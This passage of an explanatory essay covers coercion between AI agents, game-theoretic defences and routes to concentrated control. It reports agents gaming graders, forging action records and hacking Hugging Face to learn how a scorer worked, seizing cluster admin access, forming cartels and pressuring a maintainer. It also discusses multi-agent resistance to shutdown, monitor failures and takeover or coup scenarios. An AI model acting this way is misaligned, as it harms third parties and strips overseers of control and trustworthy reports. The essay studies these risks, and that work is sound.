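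Chen and Fu also examine a strategy that other researchers found by machine learning. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting its opponent, and about half the time after being exploited. Against an extortioner with a factor of 2, it averages 1.5 points a round and the extortioner averages 2. Giving in would have earned it 2.25 and the extortioner 3.5. If the extortioner later learns to be fair, both get 3. Compared with giving in, the strategy earns 0.75 less per round until the extortioner learns and 0.75 more per round afterwards, so it earns more overall only if the game lasts more than twice as long as the extortioner takes to learn.

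An extortioner that never learns imposes that loss forever. Press and Dyson assumed a fixed extortioner and an adapting victim, while Chen and Fu mostly assumed the reverse. If neither side adapts, their payoffs stay at 2 and 1.5, much as the learners in an earlier section kept extorting each other because each expected the other to yield. Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt at different speeds, and found that an unbending player could still bring about fairness if it kept some of its original behavior. Against some unbending strategies, however, an opponent that starts out uncooperative learns to defect permanently.

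Unbending players can help others too. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) simulated players with fixed neighbours and found that the number of unbending players stayed almost constant as extortioners became greedier, which limited the damage to cooperation.

### Refusing every threat

Outside repeated games, the simplest defence is a policy of never giving in. If Alice knows that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten to destroy $10,000 of his money. Bob can make his policy more believable by promising publicly to keep to it, because breaking the promise would damage his credibility. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States, which has a declared policy of refusing terrorists' ransom demands.

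Refusing to pay is costly when it fails to deter threats. Paying costs Bob $1,000 per threat, while refusing costs him $10,000 each time Alice follows through. If threateners always follow through, refusal saves him money only if it prevents more than nine in ten threats. With a demand of $9,000, it would need to prevent just over one in ten. Refusal may fail to deter Alice because she committed herself before learning of Bob's policy, or because she thinks he is bluffing.

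Coordination could make threats easier to refuse. Suppose Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If all ten would retaliate on behalf of any one of them, she would have less to gain from threatening each person and just as much to lose. But each of the ten would prefer to let the others retaliate, and if they all left it to the others, Alice could threaten them one at a time.

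The policy also requires Bob to recognise a threat. An agent that refused every demand backed by a consequence would refuse to pay its electricity bill. Under the test described earlier, the electricity company isn't making a threat, because it would cut off customers who never pay even if doing so couldn't influence anyone. But the same test counts tit-for-tat as a threat, because part of the point of retaliating is to change the other player's behaviour. An agent that treated fair retaliation as extortion could get stuck in mutual defection with a partner that wanted only an even split.

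So the agent also has to judge what a fair demand would be, usually without knowing the other side's costs. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests asking whether the average agent benefits from a practice, a test that would rule out extortion but allow proportionate punishment. This may be a good principle for writing laws, but it is hard to apply during a negotiation.

### Something harmless to threaten

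A surrogate goal avoids this problem by making threats less harmful without trying to stop them. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal to attract threats. Bob might have his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her destroying his $10,000. She could then threaten to burn the $500 instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of being paid.

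Suppose the agent gives in half the time and Alice always follows through. Without the surrogate goal, each threat costs Bob $5,500 on average. With it, he loses only the $1,000 he pays when the agent gives in, which averages $500 per threat. Alice expects to gain $250 either way, so she has no reason to resist the change.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often models gave in to each. A prompt explaining the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, came much closer to producing the same response to both threats. So did a method with three separate prompts, in which the model first detected a surrogate threat,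 then rewrote it as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The separation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less willing to give in, which would give Alice reason to return to real threats.

The researchers also checked whether the models had started trying to save burning money when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed behaviour in these situations by about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones might well follow a simple prompt better. A larger gap is that no threatener took part, so the experiment did not test whether one would switch to threatening the surrogate.

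Alice might not switch to threatening the surrogate, since the two threats are equally profitable. Bob could have his agent give in slightly less often to real threats, but then he has to get the difference right without knowing Alice's situation. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) focuses on the possibility that he may not know how third parties would react if she carried out each threat. For example, burning her own money might earn her less disapproval than ruining Bob. That would draw her to the surrogate, but it could also make threatening him more attractive than before.

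### Changing the stakes without choosing a winner

Surrogate goals are a special case of what game theorists call safe Pareto improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, define these as binding agreements that leave every player at least as well off however they would have played. Their main example is a game of Chicken in which the column player has a third move, Concede, that it would never choose by itself. The players agree to make their choices symbolically, then carry out whatever actions and payments the agreement attaches to the result:

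| Symbolic choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Row dares, column swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Row swerves, column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the change gives neither player a reason to choose differently. The extra money comes from Concede, the outcome with the largest total payoff. It pays the row player 8 and the column player nothing, and the row player then passes some of the 8 to the column player. If both players dare, they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they actually crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

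Two players can agree to renegotiate if their original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome. Agreements to avoid conflict are usually difficult because the players have to say who would have backed down, but this one doesn't require that. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve would never agree to a coin toss, but both can agree to renegotiate if they would otherwise crash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version for programs.

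In ordinary Chicken without Concede, no outcome has a total payoff above 6, so the players can't fund better payoffs for every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is for the players never to actually crash, and to sell an outsider a contract that pays 24, the amount they would have lost in a crash, if both symbolically dare. If each dares one time in six, the contract is worth 2/3, and selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5.33 to 6.

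These agreements require commitments that both sides can rely on, and agents able to make such commitments could also use them for threats. Several improvements are often possible, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements more common but tended to make that disagreement harder to settle. The agreements also don't make the split fair. A player that would have bullied the other into swerving still gets the better result, while the other benefits because conflicts do less damage.

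### Every act of cooperation is a risk

An agent that always defects cannot be exploited, but it never gains from cooperation. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, prove that this trade-off is unavoidable but can become small in a long game. They call a strategy $\epsilon$-safe if its expected payoff against any opponent is at most $\epsilon$ below what it could have guaranteed. An agent can start by risking a small amount on cooperation. If the other player responds well, the agent can risk its winnings too without endangering the original guarantee. Its willingness to cooperate then grows like compound interest, so its early caution matters less the longer the game goes on.

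Their agent, ARCTIC, follows this rule. Roman and colleagues tested it in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas that paid 0.75 a round for mutual cooperation and 0.25 for mutual defection:

| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Agent trained to cooperate | 55.2 | 9.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting with nothing to risk | 34.1 | 24.8 |
| ARCTIC, starting with a larger stake | 45.4 | 24.6 |

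The larger stake raised each ARCTIC agent's score against its copy by 11 points and lowered its score against the defector by only 0.2. But agents paired with their copies still earned well below the 75 points each that full cooperation would bring.

ARCTIC does not protect against extortion. It guarantees roughly the payoff for mutual defection, and an extortioner leaves its victim slightly more than that. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent could push the agent below a fair share without triggering its defences.

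### Joining others against a hostile group

Some threats are too strong for one agent to resist. Kretchmer and Crandall (2026), in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, studied such threats in a game where ten players each start with a popularity of 100. In every round, each player divides its tokens among three uses: keeping them for defence, giving them to other players to raise those players' popularity, and attacking other players to steal their popularity. Tokens have more effect when a more popular player uses them. Two thieves that always attack the weakest victim together can destroy the other eight players one by one.

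Kretchmer and Crandall evolved the other agents over 200 generations in games with two thieves present. The agents differed in whom they trained with. The table gives their average final popularity, for versions that couldn't send messages:

| Trained with | With two thieves | Without thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen agents | 81 | 123 |
| Copies of themselves | 149 | 283 |
| Half copies, half random | 136 | 240 |

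All three groups nearly always defeated the thieves, but they differed in how much they gave up to do so. Agents that had trained with random partners kept 81% of their tokens for defence, which left little to share. Those that had trained with copies kept 44% and learned to fight back together. Messages raised their average to 181 when thieves were present. A mechanism meant to imitate fear made little difference by itself.

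Developers can't count on this result in a market, where agents from rival companies may never have trained together. The agents also failed against some agents tuned to imitate people, which cooperated until they were powerful and then eliminated the rest. Kretchmer and Crandall think the best defence would be to stop any player from becoming so strong, but their agents didn't learn to do this. A coalition that could do it would have to decide whose growth to stop, and it could use the same power against a harmless player.

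### Safeguards in deployment

The people who deploy agents can also change the conditions that make coercion possible. Limiting permissions has the most direct experimental support. In Borah's common-pool games, a player that chose last but could take only $30 did much less damage than one that could take everything. When trained to help with a user's goal, Yang and colleagues' assistants disempowered a bystander far more often once they could freeze it. Anthropic's agents could lock one another out because they had administrator rights. But limiting permissions can't stop an agent from gaining power by trade, as the vending agent did when it made a rival dependent on its supplies.

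The evidence on whether lasting identities help agents resist coercion is mixed. Agents need to recognise a coercer before they can avoid or punish it, but recognition also helps coercers choose their victims. The dominance hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues observed weakened when agents couldn't tell who they were facing, and the best strategies in Knight and colleagues' tournament exploited only the opponents that tolerated it. An identity that shows which person or company is responsible for an agent could preserve accountability while revealing less about how easily the agent gives in.

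Reputation seems to affect whom people want to play with. After Becks and Milinski's experiment, students rated how much they would like to play with their partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players received an average of 2.0, and extortioners who had been the only one eligible for the bonus received 5.1. But nobody in that experiment could change partners. Being able to leave a relationship protects people only if the weaker side can do it too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, only one player in each group could replace a partner, and 13 of the 29 players with this power became extortioners. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents a round and their partners earned 16.1, while players with the same power who didn't extort earned 22.1.

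There is less evidence about third parties that act on complaints. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the threat of prosecution may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare in human society. In the vending arena, complaints led only to an automatic reply, so those games don't test the effect of enforcement. Before joining a cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it, which suggests that credible enforcement might have influenced it. Andon Labs could test this by running the same games with a manager that investigates complaints and fines offenders. The manager would need to verify complaints, or agents could coerce one another by threatening to file false ones.

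Developers can also test several agents together before release. These tests have already revealed conduct that other tests missed, including Opus 5's cartels. But a test that used only copies of one strong model could make it look fair, since Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with equals and extorted naive learners. A thorough test would include weaker agents that adapt. It would also train an attacker against the finished model, as Weis and colleagues did, to see what the model concedes under pressure. A model that recognises the test may still behave better than it would in use.

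Developers can't rely on customers to demand these safeguards. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* found that people electing a representative for their group favoured those who got other groups to contribute more than their own did. Many people might choose AI agents in the same way.

### Training that could teach both

Training a model to withstand exploitation may also teach it to exploit others. When Anthropic omitted business training and practice against adversarial agents from Opus 4.8, the model lied less but fell for more scams. The skills overlap, since a negotiator that can tell when a supplier is bluffing can probably also tell when its own bluff will work. Preparing to defend oneself can also look hostile. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that other agents may be unable to tell whether an agent is preparing counterthreats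 or threats of its own.

Resistance and coercion differ, however, in what the agent asks for. Players using tit-for-tat or generous strategies resist an extortioner but never try to score higher than it does. Becks and Milinski's students had the same means of resisting with or without a bonus for outscoring their opponent, but mostly began to extort when there was one. Kretchmer and Crandall's agents learned to attack thieves together, and the researchers saw none of them turn on weaker players after becoming powerful. Developers might therefore avoid much of the problem by rewarding a model for refusing bad deals but not for beating the other side.

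This is harder in real negotiations, where nobody knows exactly what an even split would be. A model rewarded for profit may learn to treat any unfavorable price as exploitation. Developers could test the idea by training two copies of a model against dishonest suppliers, rewarding one copy for profit and the other for avoiding prices worse than a known market rate. They could then compare how much each copy lost to scams and how often it threatened honest rivals. If the second copy resisted scams without making more threats, developers wouldn't have to choose between a model that is easy to cheat and one that bullies others.

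## From coercive agents to concentrated control

In the experiments described so far, agents coerced one another for points, simulated dollars or control of a test program. Anyone who fears that a few agents or people could end up controlling everyone else this way has to defend four premises:

1. Some agents gain by coercing others.
2. They can turn those gains into more leverage.
3. Rival agents fail to stop them, and so do companies, courts and regulators.
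4. This continues until a few agents, or a few people, hold control.

If each of the four premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 41% likely. At 50% each, it is 6% likely. But coercion between agents is only one route to concentrated control, so a low probability for it doesn't make the other routes unlikely.

### From gains to leverage

Coercion often doesn't benefit the agent that uses it, but the argument requires only that it does in some settings. One such setting may be the market described earlier, in which a single, rarely updated model sets prices for many small buyers.

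It is less clear what a coercive agent can do with the resources it gains. Suppose it starts with 1% of a market's resources, and its holdings grow by 10% a year while everyone else's grow by 5%. It would need 99 years to reach half of the total, which leaves the others plenty of time to react. If its holdings grew by 50% a year instead, it would need 13 years. Growth that fast is more plausible if each gain makes the next one easier. Copying AI systems could have this effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that human expertise takes years to train, whereas a company can replicate an AI system for the cost of the computing power. An agent that gains computing power can therefore add AI workers almost at once, without recruiting anyone who might refuse.

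Law and ownership should slow the concentration of control. AI systems aren't legal persons, so an agent's winnings belong to whoever runs it, and that person can spend the money or switch the agent off. Courts can also cancel agreements that people made under duress. These limits work fairly well for money but less well for access and information, which an agent can use without owning and which a court can't easily take back once the agent has copied them. They also don't prevent concentration when the owner wants the gains, because the law lets the owner keep them unless someone proves that the agent took them unlawfully.

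### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents gained this kind of access without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, and had set up the agents to work separately, without internet access. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

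METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents jointly with Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents did all this to pass a test. They had already worked out how to generate the right answer to any task, but they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had found it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

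The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It often appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little of their budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Some recruiters pressed hard, for example by telling an agent that its own score was already lost but that it could still save hundreds of others. This isn't coercion by the definition used here, because the recruiter didn't threaten to do anything if the agent refused. OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A deadline is a threat only if the agent that sets it will do harm when it passes. The incident is therefore weak evidence about coercion, although it is strong evidence of what agents can do together.

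Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, objects that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached a decision. The evidence for the break-in doesn't depend on that reasoning, but conclusions about the agents' motives do, including the reassuring one that they only wanted to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Yet at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records that the investigators found were small, obvious trials of a technique for fooling the scorer, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

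### Whether groups become more ambitious

Anderson, whose essay on these incidents also discusses Claude's training for business, argues that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons:

- Formation: ambitious goals take more resources, so agents that have them are more likely to get stuck alone and to persuade or coerce others into helping.
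- Drift: if agents in a group sometimes pick up new goals, the ambitious ones will spread most, because they give an agent the most reason to seek influence.
- Selection: when people or accidents break up groups, the most persistent and best hidden survive.

Anderson calls the evidence from the OpenAI incident mixed. The agents did look for one another after getting stuck, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that its models had never solved. But they were stuck because those tasks were beyond them or impossible, not because they had ambitious goals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a similar case from mid-June. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, mainly to help one another with a web-search task. Both groups formed around modest goals. Anderson expects that as agents improve, only those with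 very ambitious goals will get stuck often. That is plausible, but even a very capable agent can get stuck on a small task if it is impossible.

There is some evidence that the agents' behavior drifted, but not that their goal did. Throughout the week that METR studied, they were trying to get a passing score. But OpenAI reports that some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might help the group. By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This fits the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and the agents' modest aim does not make that access much safer for the people who depend on the cluster.

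The evidence for selection is harder to interpret. When OpenAI rebuilt the software store in early July, it wiped an earlier message board whose importance the people in charge hadn't grasped. Agents soon built another. Anderson treats this as an example of persistence, but new agents in the same situation may have made the same discovery, in which case no selection took place. Training is a more likely way for the habit to spread. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the model most responsible for the attack. Even so, a group doesn't have to be ambitious to survive, and one with very modest aims may attract less attention and last longer.

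### Whether other agents would stop them

If many agents work for different people, each has a reason to resist any agent that tries to dominate the rest. Coercive agents also make enemies, who can join forces against them, as Kretchmer and Crandall's agents did against thieves. This balance of power is probably the best reason to doubt that coercive agents could take over.

An experiment at Google DeepMind, which Clark describes, gives it some support. A hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, with instructions not to cheat. After about an hour they had solved 37, and then one agent found a flaw in the grading program. In the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the other 34. The agents reacted in different ways:

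| Reaction | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Twenty-four agents objected to the cheating, and 14 cheated. The objectors warned others, filed reports, proposed repairs and in one case went on strike. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was reading the reports and the agents had no way to remove a false solution or penalise whoever had submitted it. Some agents switched to cheating because cheats kept claiming problems that the honest agents were still trying to solve. A balance of power therefore needs agents that can enforce rules as well as agents willing to object.

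OpenAI's agents behaved much worse. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% quickly joined in. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it. This may be partly because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, whereas DeepMind's experiment included agents that had shown no interest in cheating.

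Having many agents offers little protection if they all fail together. If ten monitors each miss a danger one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it once in ten billion times. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all ten will miss it one time in ten. Anderson worries about correlated failures because agents can influence one another through messages, and because something in a shared environment, such as a company's code, could affect every copy at once. He recommends running the monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, preferably one from a different family.

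DeepMind's agents all ran on the same model, yet some cheated and others protested, so copies of a model don't always fail together. Agents from several developers would probably disagree more often, which makes a market with many kinds of model safer in this respect than one with a single popular model. But agents that could check one another might also collude, as the vending agents did by forming cartels. A balance of power among AI systems protects people only if some of the systems act on people's behalf and can withstand the consequences of resisting.

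### Whether institutions would stop them

Agents' owners and governments are a further check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies deployments by who governs the agents. A single organisation may govern them all, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, which has no central authority. The less governance the agents share, the more an organisation depends on others to control interactions between agents.

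The OpenAI incident began in the easiest of these settings, where one company ran every agent and could have stopped them all. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network, but decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Eleven days later, agents set up the board from which they attacked Hugging Face. The incident shows that the power to stop a group of agents is of little use to people who don't recognise what they are seeing. It doesn't show that stronger controls would have failed, because OpenAI was running these tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public models.

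Courts would have to decide who was responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that once a group of people and agents is autonomous enough, any rule that respects who caused what and who knew what will sometimes leave part of the blame with nobody. For example, suppose a court follows the seemingly fair rule that nobody may bear more of the blame than their knowledge of the outcome justifies. If a developer, a customer and a supplier each knew enough to justify 20%, nobody bears the remaining 40%. Lawmakers could close the gap by making an agent's owner liable regardless of what the owner knew. That would give owners a strong reason to restrain their agents, but it could be unfair to an owner who had taken every reasonable precaution.

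*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the law should limit an agent's permissions and require outside controls that work without its cooperation, before anyone needs to stop it. One reason is a set of theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to keep their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Patience makes an agent more useful but can also strengthen this incentive.

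### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Agents that would each accept correction individually may not do so as a group. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Researchers study it with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to wait, because the person will probably block a harmful action.

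Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an example with two countries whose AI systems have detected the same threat to undersea internet cables. Each system chooses without knowing what the other will do, and its own country's payoff comes first:

| | Other acts | Other waits | Other switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Wait | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
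| Switch off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting for approval earns 5 and acting without it earns 4, so each system is corrigible by itself. If both are running, they can settle into either of two equilibria. Both can wait and each earn 6, or both can act and each earn 3, because a system that waits while the other acts earns only 2.

Agrawal and colleagues count a group as incorrigible if it has any equilibrium in which some agent would rather not wait. This test is demanding, and the bad equilibrium in this example is far from inevitable. If the other system will either act or wait, acting first is better only when the other system is more than two thirds likely to act. They therefore show that corrigible agents can fail as a group, but not how often they will.

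They also prove that the problem can arise when everyone receives the same payoff and nobody is competing. Suppose an agent thinks an action's benefit is normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\beta$ measure how often the overseer makes mistakes. The agent waits when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, an agent that expects a benefit of 0.4 will wait, because this is below the threshold of 0.5. Suppose two agents' actions bring an extra 0.15 when both act. If one agent has already decided to act, the other expects to add 0.55 by acting too, so it no longer waits. If the actions' effects are purely additive, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together, whatever their number. But any departure from additivity can make corrigibility fail for some beliefs, and most real actions affect one another.

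The main analysis covers two agents that each make one choice without communicating. Communication might let them agree to wait, much as Anthropic's agents agreed on truces, but coercion would make waiting harder. If a threatener allows only six minutes for a reply, an agent that needs a person's approval to respond may have to choose between giving in and acting without approval. Competitors could then have a reason to remove the approval step, even if nobody wants an agent that can't be corrected.

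### An AI system in control

Coercive agents might gain a lot of leverage without any of them gaining complete control. As long as no agent is much stronger than all the others combined, each has a reason to compromise, and power could stay divided among them as it is among countries. This is a serious objection to the last premise, but the agents' compromise might leave humans out. Meulemans and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate with their equals while extorting weaker learners.

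In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes how one group of AI systems might get much further. In this scenario, agents maintain a hidden presence inside the AI company that made them, draw newer and more capable models into the group, and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of how it develops future models. If governments and armed forces also depend on those models by then, the group may be able to take power by force.

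In late August 2026, Cotra thought that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. This describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not how likely a takeover is. The agents weren't especially secretive, and in early July they were so active that they crashed the software store. Cotra responds that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and could have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool people.

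Such a group could use coercion to stay together, for example by punishing members that tried to report it, or to force other systems to grant access. But OpenAI's agents needed little or no coercion, because persuasion and a readiness to follow other agents were enough. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this readiness came partly from training models to work under another agent's direction. If so, developers who focus only on threats between agents could miss the more likely way for such a group to grow.

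The group would eventually have to influence people as well. Anderson reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. This was a single attempt and far from threatening a government, but the agent needed a person's approval and tried to get it through pressure.

### Its operators in control

People who stage a coup usually need help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI systems could remove this check by doing the work themselves. They are especially concerned about systems loyal to the leaders of a company or government, and about secret loyalties that someone trains into a model and testers fail to find. They also warn that a small group could have exclusive access to the best models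 for planning, hacking and developing weapons.

Obedient agents are enough for this kind of coup, even if they haven't learned to coerce each other, because the people in charge decide whom to threaten. Coercion between agents could still help the group get into a position to stage one. If a company's agents made its competitors dependent on them, as the early version of Mythos Preview did to a rival in the vending arena, the company might become the only supplier of something everyone needs. It would also legally own what its agents gained.

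Rival companies and governments with models of their own could resist. They are a better check if no developer is far ahead and if several groups can see what the strongest models are doing. Developers can also train models to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including senior staff. This conflicts with full corrigibility, where an agent accepts every instruction from its operator. Such an agent is less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to an operator planning a coup.

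A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup by people would also make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily have other people keep those systems under control while they did so. If the systems then handed power to the plotters as instructed, that would be some evidence that they were obedient, but it would come too late for the plotters to change their minds.

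### No one in control

Kulveit and colleagues describe a third possibility, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence even though no person or AI system sets out to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies have to offer things people want because people have wages to spend.

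If AI systems tripled the size of the economy while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 20%, workers' total income would stay the same, but they would have a third of their former influence over what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to influence its policies and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

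*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is a fair challenge, because people losing their incomes would probably protest, vote for higher taxes on AI companies or disrupt the industry while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that each of these responses depends on another form of influence that is shrinking at the same time. Whether people act soon enough probably depends on how quickly they lose income compared with political power, and no one has measured that.

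Companies may remove people from their decisions even if no agent coerces another. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, without the competitor ever threatening it. But coercion could speed this up. If agents that can act without approval are better at making and resisting threats, companies will have another reason to remove people from their decisions.

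People may also give up influence willingly. In Oberman's model of AI advice, the share of decisions in which the person follows the adviser, $\varepsilon$, changes from one round to the next:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the adviser's messages encourage reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.02, the person ends up following the advice in 83% of decisions, however rarely they did so at first. The adviser never makes a threat, and the person can always ignore the advice. Oberman proves that a fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits the drop in what the person can guarantee themselves. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. But neither measure restores what the person has lost by following bad advice.
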